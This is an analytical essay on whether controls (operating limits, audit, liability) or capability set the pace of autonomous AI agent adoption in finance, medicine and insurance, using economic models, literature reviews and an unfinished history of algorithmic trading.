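# Do controls or capability set the pace of autonomous AI agents in regulated industries?

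## The claim and the evidence that could test it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task and takes actions, such as placing an order or approving a claim, with little or no human direction. Finance, medicine and insurance seem well suited to agents because so much of their work consists of decisions about orders, treatments, loans and claims. They are also among the most heavily regulated industries. A bank or hospital that lets a machine decide has to answer for the decision to a regulator, a court or a patient. People who forecast the spread of agents disagree about whether this accountability or the agents' capability sets the pace.

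Writers in several fields stress the duty. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that once agents act on their own, growth is limited by the human capacity to check outcomes and take responsibility for them, rather than by intelligence. Rinehart (2026) argues similarly from the law in *Human-by-Law* that a human attorney must file the motion and a doctor must make the final diagnosis, however much of the work a machine has done. In the trade press, Cao (2026) tells banks in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that an agent's capabilities are only part of the decision.

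In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls this sort of explanation "cope". Patel argues that firms use little AI outside coding because the models still cannot do most of the work, and that a truly human-like AI would spread very fast, much as skilled immigrants join an economy immediately. The analogy is weaker in medicine than in software, because a foreign surgeon, however skilled, usually needs a licence before operating.

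### A strong form and a weak form

The claim is that control infrastructure, not capability, is the binding constraint on handing decisions to machines in regulated sectors. Control infrastructure means the operating limits, audit and validation procedures, and liability rules that let an organisation answer for a machine's decisions. Capability means how well and how reliably a system does the task in tests under realistic conditions. A constraint is binding if relaxing it would raise adoption now, while relaxing the others would not.

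The strong form of the claim is that no diffusion happens before controls are mature. The weak form is that controls change the speed of diffusion and how much autonomy machines get. One clear case of wide use without mature controls would refute the strong form. The weak form is much harder to refute, and nobody would dispute its vaguest version, because rules obviously have some effect. It becomes interesting only when the effect is quantified, such as by how many years a missing control delays diffusion, or what share of decisions still needs human sign-off (a person's approval before the machine's output takes effect).

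The two forms also lead to different forecasts. If the strong form is right, a better model won't increase use until the rules change, but if only the weak form is right, a better model will still increase use, though perhaps with a person checking the output.

Writers who seem to support the strong form often don't. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into deploying unverified agents rather than waiting. The consultancy BCG comes closer to supporting it in *Building Enterprise AI Agents in Regulated Industries*, which warns that firms cannot easily add the necessary controls once agents run at scale. But this is advice, and BCG would have little reason to give it if firms always put controls in place first. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders, 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents, while 74% expected at least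 moderate use of agents by 2027. Either many of these organisations will build controls quickly or they do not intend to wait for them.

### What control infrastructure consists of

Operating limits set how large an order an agent may place, which accounts it may access, which cases it must pass to a person, and who can stop it.

Audit and validation cover testing before use, monitoring during use, and records that let an outsider reconstruct a decision. These controls are underdeveloped for agents. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that there are no technically rigorous, reproducible standards for auditing them. According to Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, making every autonomous action defensible to an auditor still costs too much.

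Liability rules determine who pays when an agent makes a mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts, and that developers now warn investors of possible claims over agents' actions, even where a customer configured or supervised the agent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove they have the relevant insurance. An insurer's withdrawal can therefore stop a sale that no regulator forbids.

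These parts can develop at different times, and one may make up for another. Under a liability transfer, someone other than the adopter, such as the vendor or the buyer of a loan, bears the cost of the machine's errors. A lender with such an arrangement has less reason to wait for good audit standards. So evidence that liability mattered in a sector is not evidence that audit standards did too.

### Protective controls and permissive rules

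Protective controls limit harm from automated decisions. They include required validation studies and checks that block oversized orders before they reach the exchange. Permissive rules allow, reward or pay for automation without themselves limiting harm. Examples are billing codes for machine-read scans and changes in market structure that favour fast electronic orders.

People often call both payment rules and controls "regulation" or "governance", but the difference matters for the claim. Suppose hospitals ignore a diagnostic program for ten years and then adopt it within months of a new billing code. The hospitals were waiting for money rather than for institutions to mature, because a billing code doesn't make a diagnosis safer or help a hospital defend one in court.

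Some laws fit neither description. In one of Rinehart's examples, Rhode Island requires grocery stores to run one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts. That restricts automation but does little to protect shoppers from a machine's errors. Repealing such a law would work like a permissive rule. If automation then rose, that would be evidence that a prohibition had held it back, not that firms had lacked controls.

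Sometimes one legal act both requires evidence of capability and lifts a control. When the US Food and Drug Administration clears a medical device, it requires evidence that the device works and lets the maker sell it. Adoption after clearance could then be due to either, unless another date, such as the start of payment, helps to separate the two.

### Rival explanations

The most direct rival explanation is insufficient reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability, which they measure as average accuracy, had brought only small gains in reliability. They score reliability separately from average success. For consistency of outcomes, for example, they run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks.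 An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten on a task scores 0.64, and one that succeeds in half of them scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1 because its outcome is predictable, and a user can plan around that. The models they tested predate those of late 2026, so the gap between gains in capability and gains in reliability may well have changed.

If capability includes how rarely a system fails, unreliability is a lack of capability, and a high benchmark score does not show that a capable system is going unused for lack of rules. But a firm with poor validation methods cannot tell whether its agent is reliable. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), an interview study, describes this as a "capability-deployment verification gap". The checks its participants used caught particular faults but did not fully establish that an output met requirements. From outside, it is hard to tell an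 unreliable agent, which needs better engineering, from one that nobody can prove reliable, which needs better audit.

Profitability is another rival explanation for the pace of adoption. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), the classic study of diffusion, explained much of the variation in how quickly and how widely American farmers adopted the new seed by how profitable the switch was in each area. Farmers did not answer to a supervisor for their choice of seed, so profitability can produce long and uneven lags even without controls.

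The pace may also depend on how quickly firms redesign work. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recounts that factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged whole buildings around them. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, likewise expects firms to need time to restructure their operations around AI. Users' habits may matter too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by its coding agent nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which neither a new rule nor a new capability explains well. Users seem to have trusted the agent more as they gained experience, though Anthropic also mentions product improvements and more ambitious tasks.

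Several constraints can hold at once. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) lists three for legal services: restrictive practice rules, litigation in which each side's productivity gains cancel the other's, and the limited speed of judges and other human decision-makers. Lifting the practice rules alone might therefore achieve little, but that would not show that they had never mattered.

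### Four dates

Three older technologies have a long enough history for us to compare these explanations: algorithmic trading (programs that place orders on exchanges), clinical decision support (software that advises clinicians or makes a diagnosis) and automated underwriting (software that decides on loan applications). Four kinds of date matter in each history.

- The capability date is when a system first matches practitioners in a realistic test.
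- The permission date is when a permissive rule first allows the machine's decision or pays for it. Where permission and payment arrive separately, each needs its own date.
- The control date is when binding operating limits, a validation duty and a settled rule on liability all apply to the decision. Since the three seldom arrive together, the last of them is the fair test of "mature".
- The adoption dates are when machines handle 10% and then 50% of eligible decisions, meaning all decisions of the kind that the technology addresses.

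The adoption lag is the time from the capability date to either adoption date.

The 10% mark has a precedent in Griliches's work, which dated hybrid corn's entry into an area by when it reached 10% penetration (Stokey, 2018). Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each area, s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))), where s is the share of use at time t, K is the ceiling that use approaches, b sets the slope, and m is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the climb from 10% to 50% takes about 2.2/b years. If the ceiling is 40%, use never reaches 50%. Under the strong form of the claim, controls fix where the curve starts, while under the weak form they can affect its slope or ceiling. For instance, a permanent requirement of human sign-off might leave the start unchanged but cap the share of decisions that machines make alone.

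Counting decisions is stricter than counting users. Adoption is the choice of one firm or professional to use a technology, and diffusion is its spread across the sector. The two can differ widely. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Agent use is even harder to count because banks have no clear definition of agentic AI, and Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating banks' claims of adoption with skepticism.

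Each explanation predicts a different order of dates.

| Explanation | Order it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls, strong form | Capability, then control, then 10% and 50% | Machines handle 10% of decisions before the control date |
| Controls, weak form | Capability first; 10% may precede control, but use speeds up or human sign-off recedes after it | Neither speed nor autonomy changes around the control date |
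| Insufficient reliability | 10% soon after capability, wherever the control date falls | A long wait after a system has matched practitioners |
| Payment | Capability and control both early; 10% soon after payment begins | Wide use without payment, or payment without a response |
| Slow redesign of work | Capability, permission and control all early; a long climb from 10% to 50% | A sharp rise straight after a rule change |

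Slow redesign could also produce the order of events that the strong form predicts, and so could payment if the money came last. A history that follows this order therefore only weakly supports the strong form. A different order would be much more informative. Where the capability and control dates fall within a year or two of each other, we can learn little from the history about which of them mattered.

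### Where historical comparison goes wrong

Three cases that were not chosen at random can refute a universal claim such as the strong form, but they cannot establish the average effect of controls across sectors. These cases also left long records because they survived. A capable machine that hospitals dropped because no insurer would cover it would be excellent evidence for the controls claim, but it would leave almost no trace. So would a machine that had all its paperwork in order but failed because it worked poorly, which would be evidence for the capability claim. It is hard to say which way the missing cases bias the comparison.

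Controls may also exist because adoption was already under way. New curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that halt a falling market, followed the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading may have played a part. Automated trading came before these curbs and prompted them, but someone who looked only at its growth afterwards might credit the curbs with that growth. The order is even harder to establish because firms act on the date they expect a control to take effect. Duties under the EU's AI Act that were due to apply on 2 August 2026 now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, and according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* the amending regulation entered into force six days before the original deadline. A firm that held back an agent until August 2026 was responding to a deadline that was later postponed.

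Capability dates are the most open to dispute. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, seemed highly accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains that one of the tool's inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the model had in effect been given the answer. Dating the tool's capability from the internal test would have made adoption look long delayed, and missing controls would have seemed the obvious cause. The opposite error is to infer capability from adoption. Patel infers from the AI companies' small revenues that their models cannot do most knowledge work, which assumes that nothing else keeps customers away. Calling controls mature only once firms have begun to adopt is circular in the same way. The dates for capability and for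 mature controls both have to come from evidence other than the adoption curve.

Even correct dates show only the order of events. To tell whether a constraint was binding, we need to know what would have happened without it. A natural experiment gets closer to that, because a rule changes for some firms or places and not for others, for reasons unrelated to how ready they were to automate. Suppose two states each automate 10% of loan decisions, and one then clarifies liability. Two years later, the share is 30% in that state and 22% in the other. The second state's 12-point rise estimates what would have happened anyway, through better software or falling costs, for example, and the remaining 8 points are the estimated effect of the rule. The inference fails if the two states were already on different paths, or if the first also began to subsidise automation that year. Rinehart counts seven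 US states that have recently passed laws requiring human involvement in insurance coverage or reimbursement decisions, which leaves the other states for comparison. The type of rule also matters, because an experiment on a billing code would measure the effect of payment rather than the effect of controls.

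## Economic models of when a firm hands a decision to a machine

A simple inequality shows how capability, controls and liability trade off against each other. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any industry. A firm gains by automating a decision if

b − p(1 − d)Ls − k > 0

Here b is the saving per decision compared with paying a person to make it, p is the machine's error rate, and d is the share of errors that controls catch before those errors do harm. L is the loss from each error that gets through, s is the share of that loss the adopter bears, and k is the cost of controls per decision.

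Suppose automation saves $10 a decision and an uncaught error costs $5,000.

| Case | Expected loss to the adopter | Cost of controls | Net gain per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% error rate, no controls, adopter bears all losses | $50 | $0 | −$40 |
| Error rate falls to 0.1% | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| 1% error rate, controls catch 95% of errors | $2.50 | $2 | $5.50 |
| 1% error rate, no controls, someone else bears all losses | $0 | $0 | $10 |

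In the first case no firm automates, but a better machine, a $2 control or a liability transfer would each be enough alone to change that. Capability and controls are substitutes here, because a firm can either pay for checks on a mediocre machine or use an excellent one without them.

This substitution works only within a range of error rates. Automation pays at any error rate below 3.2% with the $2 control and below 0.2% without it, so the control changes the firm's decision only for machines between those two rates. Below about 0.04%, the control costs the adopter more than it saves. Calling controls the binding constraint on agents in effect assumes that today's agents fall within a range like this one. The range also depends on the cost of an error. If an error costs $500,000, as a missed diagnosis might, the range is 0.002% to 0.032%, so the same machine could be good enough for one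 sector and far too error-prone for another.

A vendor that takes on an expected loss of $50 will want at least $50 for it, which wipes out the saving from the liability transfer in the last row. The transfer is free only if the people who bear the loss can't refuse it or don't see it coming. For society as a whole, the machine still loses $40 a decision. Catalini and colleagues describe this danger, in which firms keep the gains from unverified agents and leave the risks to everyone else. A free transfer also removes the adopter's reason to buy the $2 control, since the control would save the adopter nothing.

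### When controls become a gate

Controls limit automation no matter how capable the machine is if the law requires them at any error rate. Suppose a perfect machine would save a firm $10 a decision before the cost of controls, but a person must approve every decision. If each approval costs $9 in staff time, the firm can gain at most $1 a decision. If it costs $11, the firm never automates.

Controls can also hold back adoption if nobody can learn the error rate without an audit. Suppose a firm thinks a machine's error rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. Its expected loss from errors is $27.50 a decision, so it declines to use the machine, although at the lower rate the machine would earn it $5 a decision. The firm would have to be about 89% sure of the lower rate before going ahead.

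A vendor could also convince a buyer without an audit by offering to cover all losses for $7 a decision. At a 0.1% error rate, the vendor would make $2 a decision and the buyer would gain $3. A vendor whose machine errs at 1% would lose $43 a decision on the same offer, so the warranty is evidence of quality, provided the vendor has the money to pay claims.

The adopter may be just as unsure about s, its own share of the loss. In the interview study *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), clinicians wondered who would answer for a mistake, and one participant described using AI tools as "at your own peril". The same participant said that judges fear an incorrect decision could count against them if they later run for office, a harm that no vendor's warranty would cover. Others complained that the tools fit badly into existing work, which lowers b in the inequality. Interviews like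 these can identify obstacles to adoption but cannot show which one is binding.

The cost of controls also depends on what is being checked. Catalini and colleagues argue that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first widely adopted uses of generative AI because people can verify them in seconds. That is plausible, but a low L would explain the same pattern, since a bad image does little harm. Catalini and colleagues also expect human checking to remain expensive as machine work gets cheaper, and they warn against using AI to check AI, because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. A control that seemed to catch 95% of errors in tests might then catch far fewer in use.

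*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives another reason thorough checking is expensive. In its formal model, light checks catch obvious errors, while deeper checks require independent recomputation or an expert's opinion. A worker who finds an error must also redo the task. Raising the share of errors caught from 95% to 99% may therefore increase costs far out of proportion to the four-point gain.

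The inequality treats automation as all or nothing, whereas firms often review some of an agent's actions and let the rest through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a conceptual model of that choice, in which the cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If h is at least as large as c, the firm should review everything. Otherwise the best share is a = (c − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of 1. Take a review cost of $10 and β = 1.5. An error rate of 0.1% and a $5,000 loss give an expected harm of $5, and the firm should leave only a third of actions unreviewed. It should stop reviewing altogether only once expected harm falls to $2.50, which is an error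 rate of 0.05%. So a machine can be good enough for wide use and still not good enough for full autonomy. That fits the weak form of the controls claim, but here the limit on autonomy comes from the error rate and the cost of review, without any rule.

### Waiting for the law to settle

In the models so far, the firm chooses once and knows the rules. A real firm may not know how a court will divide the losses, and it can often wait to find out. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) builds a general theory of investment on the facts that firms cannot undo most investments and that uncertainty about the future never goes away.

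*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) uses a simple example to show why waiting can be worth money. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year, which sells for $100. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At a 10% discount rate, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost year of sales would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the firm should build at once.

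The same logic applies to liability. An agent might make 100,000 decisions a year, saving $10 on each but erring 0.3% of the time at $5,000 an error, for an average loss from errors of $15 a decision. Installing it costs $1 million, which the firm cannot recover. In a year, a court will decide whether the vendor or the firm pays for all errors, including those already made, and each outcome is equally likely. If the vendor pays, the firm earns $10 a decision from then on. If the firm has to pay, it switches the agent off, because running it would lose $5 a decision. At a 10% discount rate, the firm waits for the ruling, because waiting is worth about $4.55 million and deploying now is worth $4.25 million.

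If the error rate fell to 0.1%, the firm would earn $5 a decision even if the court ruled against it, and would soon recover its $1 million. The ruling wouldn't change its choice, so it has no reason to wait. Uncertain liability delays only those machines that an adverse ruling would make unprofitable, and there are fewer of them as capability improves.

Pindyck listed uncertainty about future regulation among the possible deterrents to investment, and suggested that stable, credible policy might encourage investment more than tax incentives do. For AI agents, this would mean that a strict but settled liability rule could speed adoption more than a subsidy would. Pindyck conceded that the theory did not show how large these effects were.

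Firms may have a reason to wait even where the law is clear. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system, run a pilot, or wait while the technology improves. A system installed today captures only part of the later improvement, because upgrading it requires new engineering, workflows and controls. Leaving aside what the firm learns from running the system, faster progress favours waiting over deploying if the probability that the firm will want to deploy later exceeds the share of the improvement that today's system would capture. If that probability is 80% and the share is 30%, for example, news of faster progress makes the firm less inclined to deploy now. A pilot is better than waiting if what the firm learns from it is worth more than the pilot costs.

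Missing controls could explain why an industry has many pilots and few full deployments, but so could rapid progress, which gives firms a reason to wait. Tewari leaves out competition, however, and a firm that fears losing customers to a faster rival has less to gain from waiting.

### Learning about harm by using the machine

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but there is some chance of a "disaster", in which it does serious damage and some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. The longer no disaster occurs, the less likely one seems. In their example, the chance starts at 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about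 8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner acting for society adopts the technology in a sector once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it later. The least dangerous sectors go first, and adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress slows adoption because the model assumes that damage grows with capability. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster progress speeds up adoption. The 60-year figure also depends heavily on the 4% discount rate. At that rate, the present value of an endless stream of damage is about 71 times the first year's damage if the damage grows by 2.6% a year, but 500 times if it grows by 3.8%.

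These results describe what a planner should do. Firms in the model adopt sooner than the planner would because they bear only part of the damage, like an adopter with a low s. They may also adopt in the wrong order, starting in sectors where most of the harm falls on outsiders. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider taxes that differ by sector, or a ban on use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Their model supports putting controls first, but for firms left to themselves it predicts the reverse of the strong form.

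The case for delay depends heavily on how people find out about harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use reveals it sooner. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and there is a 30% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case full adoption also does damage of 4. The expected result in the first period is a loss of 0.2. But full use shows whether the technology is harmful, so in the next period society either keeps the benefit or drops the technology. If the next period counts for 90% as much as the first, this adds 0.63, which makes adopting at once worthwhile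 despite the expected first-period loss.

The results change again if society cannot reverse adoption. The table shows how learning affects early adoption, compared with no learning.

| How harm comes to light | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower if the planner would have adopted anyway, possibly faster if not |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if the planner would have adopted anyway, otherwise no change |

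Which row fits AI agents depends on how much a firm can learn in the lab and how easily it can reverse the decision. Gans expects lab learning to work where a product behaves the same way in the world as it did in tests, and to work less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. A bank can run an agent on old loan files and count its mistakes, but it can't learn from those files how applicants or staff will behave once they know that an agent decides. Lab results can also mislead, as they did with the Epic sepsis tool, which seemed accurate until hospitals used it. Reversibility is a matter of degree too, because switching an agent off is easy only until the firm has dismissed the people who used to do the work.

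If some failures appear only in use, the strong form is impossible to meet, because nobody can fully develop a control for failures that nobody has seen. Controls and use would have to grow together. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning and recommend that the regulator cap how quickly a technology may scale up, adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that such a cap gives society the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know what the firm knows or how far its interests differ from society's. Roughly, a firm that stays below the cap does so because it sees value in waiting to see whether bad news arrives, and society benefits from that caution too. They add that slower scaling also gives more time to write rules and develop safeguards.

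Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a choice between immediate release and a trial in a sandbox (a restricted test setting), after which the regulator releases or withdraws the system. They argue that a tax on expected harm is not enough, because developers have different beliefs about how risky their systems are and the regulator can't observe those beliefs.

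### Why controls may follow capability

The models above mostly treat the quality of controls as given, but somebody has to build them. In the numerical example, the $2 control is useless for a machine with a 20% error rate, which would lose $42 a decision even if the control caught 95% of its errors. Nobody has a reason to develop the control until the error rate gets close to 3.2%, so improvements in capability would come first and lead people to build controls.

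Higher volume pushes in the same direction. An audit programme that costs $1 million a year adds $100 to the cost of each decision if the agent makes 10,000 of them, but only $1 if it makes a million. Insurers also need a record of losses before they can price a policy with any confidence, and they can get that record only once agents are in use.

Visible harm also creates demand for controls, as the Flash Crash did for curbs on trading. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo which found that industry can respond to newly discovered harms by putting substantial effort into safer technology. But the pressure can reduce innovation. In other work, Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

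This complicates the test of dates. Suppose agents reach a 1% error rate in one year, controls mature two years later, and use takes off the year after that. That order would fit the strong form. But if the improvement in agents made the controls worth building, an earlier improvement would have brought forward both the controls and the adoption. Capability would still have set the pace, even though controls were the last obstacle to fall. This is another reason to trust natural experiments more than dates alone.

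### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

The best-known argument that safety slows the spread of AI comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption and diffusion each have their own speed limits. They think the limits that come from safety are already extremely strong in highly consequential tasks, where regulation such as the FDA's supervision of medical devices often enforces them.

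Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what will happen to them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most use simple statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex methods are rare, and they found no use of transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. They give safety as a major reason, since a complex model's behavior is harder to predict across all the conditions it may meet.

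The list is weaker evidence for the controls claim than it first appears. Narayanan and Kapoor say that these applications have proliferated. Organisations did hand over consequential decisions, or at least much of the work behind them, but were slow to adopt the newest kind of model. Safety need not be the reason for that delay. Elsewhere in the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chance limits how well anyone can predict many social outcomes. If so, a simple regression may already predict them nearly as well as possible, and a more complex model would offer little extra benefit even if it were perfectly safe.

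Self-driving cars are a better example. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Cars also improve through a loop of driving, collecting data and updating the software, but this took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. The danger of errors slowed the improvement in capability, so "controls or capability" is partly a false choice. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, did better commercially than Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which took more risks. They believe that safety contributed to Waymo's success. Cruise's loss of its licence supports this view, but the comparison covers only a handful of companies.

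Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* lists laws and norms as one of several limits on diffusion, alongside safety, learning curves, and organisational change, and notes that regulation "can spur or inhibit" diffusion. In the essay that makes the same argument, he and Kapoor expect market forces to produce most of the new methods of control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They are sceptical of requiring a person to approve every action, because they think the person usually ends up as a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring, and devices that stop a system when it crosses a set limit.

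A critical response from 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts much of this. It grants that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields and that institutions hold it back, but replies that this slowness is a fact about the institutions, not the technology. That is an objection to the word "normal" more than to the forecast of slow adoption. The response also makes two points against the forecast itself. The essay compares generative AI with the personal computer, while the critic thinks social media, search and smartphones, which took off within years, are closer matches. The critic also objects that a survey of individual adults misses companies that build AI into their own systems. Both points are reasonable for AI in general but less convincing for a hospital or bank, since people could join social networks without a validation study.

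The chess example raises a harder problem for human sign-off. For years people argued that a human and a computer together would beat the computer alone, but by about 2013, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human had become useless. If lending or diagnosis went the same way, the approving person would add to k and hardly anything to d. A legal duty to keep that person would then slow adoption and provide hardly any protection beyond having someone to blame.

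*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis whose draft Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed, gives further reasons to doubt the forecast. AI may be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, so that firms would not need to reorganise first. Even if most organisations are cautious, they might be outcompeted by a few start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws. *Lab vs. Life* concludes that the slow scenario depends partly on a prediction about the technology and partly on people choosing to keep human supervision and other safety measures when capable AI makes it tempting to give them up. Because the pace depends partly on that choice, it can change quickly.

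Narayanan and Kapoor have added evidence on particular obstacles since the original essay. Kapoor ran reliability tests with Rabanser and others, and Narayanan and Kapoor published work on legal services with Curl in 2026. Only the legal services work describes limits that better models would not remove.

The argument about reckless competitors is weakest in licensed industries. A taxi company could lose customers to Uber before regulators responded, but a bank's customers can't easily move to a firm that isn't legally allowed to take deposits. Such competitors are a greater threat where part of the business doesn't require a license, or where they can legally pass their losses to someone else.

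## Algorithmic trading: which came first, use or controls

A trading algorithm decides whether to buy or sell a security, how much, when and at what price, then sends the order without human approval. Programs have done this on stock markets since the 1980s, so the history is long enough to provide all four dates. In the United States, most share trades already involved trading programs when a federal rule first required brokers to check orders before they reached the market.

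### What the programs do, and whom they replaced

A pension fund that tried to sell 500,000 shares at once would push the price down. Its execution algorithm might instead sell a few hundred shares at a time over the day. People at the fund still choose what to sell, and the program decides the timing and size of each sale.

An automated market maker offers to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and keeps the difference, called the spread. If it buys at $20.00 and sells at $20.01, it makes a cent a share. If the price moves between the two trades, the market maker can lose far more than a cent, so it has to change its quotes faster than others can trade against them.

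High-frequency trading has no legal definition. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* quotes a 2010 description by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, of professionals who trade their own money at extreme speed, hold positions very briefly, cancel many of their orders and end the day holding little. Many of these firms are market makers, while others exploit tiny price differences between exchanges. Some strategies reportedly make money on only 51% of trades and rely on hundreds or thousands of repetitions a day. A person approving each trade would be far too slow and would also miss the main danger, which is a fault that repeats.

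The market maker on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) used to be a person, called a specialist. For most of the exchange's history, as Traflet and Gruver recount in *The Quixotic Quest for Fairness* (2015), every trade in a stock had to go through its specialist, who stood at a fixed post on the floor and matched buyers with sellers. In return, specialists had to keep the market "fair and orderly", if necessary by buying with their own firm's capital when everyone else was selling. They sometimes failed to do so, as after President Kennedy's assassination in 1963, when some protected their own interests and others ran short of capital. But the duty was a kind of protective control, and the firms that took over most of the specialists' work were not bound by it.

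### A capable machine and a keyboard rule

The best-known early system belonged to Thomas Peterffy, an options trader. In an interview carried by Public Radio Tulsa (2015), Peterffy recalled spending about nine months on a way to price options by computer. But in 1977 traders worked by shouting in a pit, so his engineers built early tablet computers, one of which caught fire, for use on the floor.

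In 1987, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2012), engineers wired a Nasdaq stock market terminal to their own computer, which then traded by itself. A senior Nasdaq official objected that all orders had to be entered through the keyboard and gave them a week to comply. They built a robot with rubber fingers to type the orders.

The story is probably right in outline, but both broadcasts rely on Peterffy's own account, so they do not confirm each other. The dates also vary a little. A biography in CFA Society New York's *Thomas Peterffy* has an automated options system running in 1982 and a more integrated one by 1986. Nasdaq began as a system for displaying dealers' prices and did not legally become an exchange until 2006, although the broadcasts call it the first electronic stock exchange. According to the SEC Historical Society, its designers might have attempted more if small brokers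 had not feared narrower spreads and NYSE members had not feared losing business.

Nobody ran a controlled comparison between Peterffy's computer and human dealers, but trading against professionals with one's own money is a fairly realistic test. That makes 1987 a reasonable date for when computers became capable of trading some stocks automatically, though it is too early for automating a whole market.

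The keyboard rule restricted automation without reducing the harm from errors, much like Rhode Island's rule on staffed checkouts. It did not limit the size of an order or require anyone to test the program, and it delayed Peterffy by about a week. The arrangements on the NYSE floor were a much bigger obstacle, because a machine there could not bypass the specialist.

Meanwhile, large investors were using computers to send orders for whole baskets of stocks, which was called program trading. Under one strategy, portfolio insurance, investors sold more as prices fell. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index lost more than a fifth of its value. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* (Angel, Harris and Spatt, 2010) blames both traders who followed computer-generated strategies and the exchanges' own systems, whose failure made matters worse.

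Over the next few years the exchanges agreed to halt all trading after very large falls, and the NYSE restricted some program trading on volatile days. These protective controls came before high-frequency trading, but they dealt with movements of the whole market or with one strategy, so a firm could obey all of them and still run an untested program.

### The rules that let machines in

Congress told the SEC in 1975 to link the country's stock markets into a national system. Fixed commissions ended the same year. Traflet and Gruver argue that the lost commission income pushed brokerage firms into trading for their own profit, and that the first trading algorithms grew out of this trading in the 1980s and 1990s. New SEC rules in 1997 and 1998 made it easier for electronic venues, which match orders by computer, to compete with the established markets.

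Decimal prices changed the economics of market making. US stocks had traditionally moved in eighths of a dollar, so a dealer who bought and sold 1,000 shares at the smallest possible spread earned $125. The exchanges moved to sixteenths and then, by April 2001, to cents, which cut the smallest spread on the same trade to $10. That is poor pay for a person's time, but automated trading can be profitable on much less. Rosenblatt Securities, a research firm cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that high-frequency firms once made about a tenth of a cent per share, or $1 on 1,000 shares, and later only half that.

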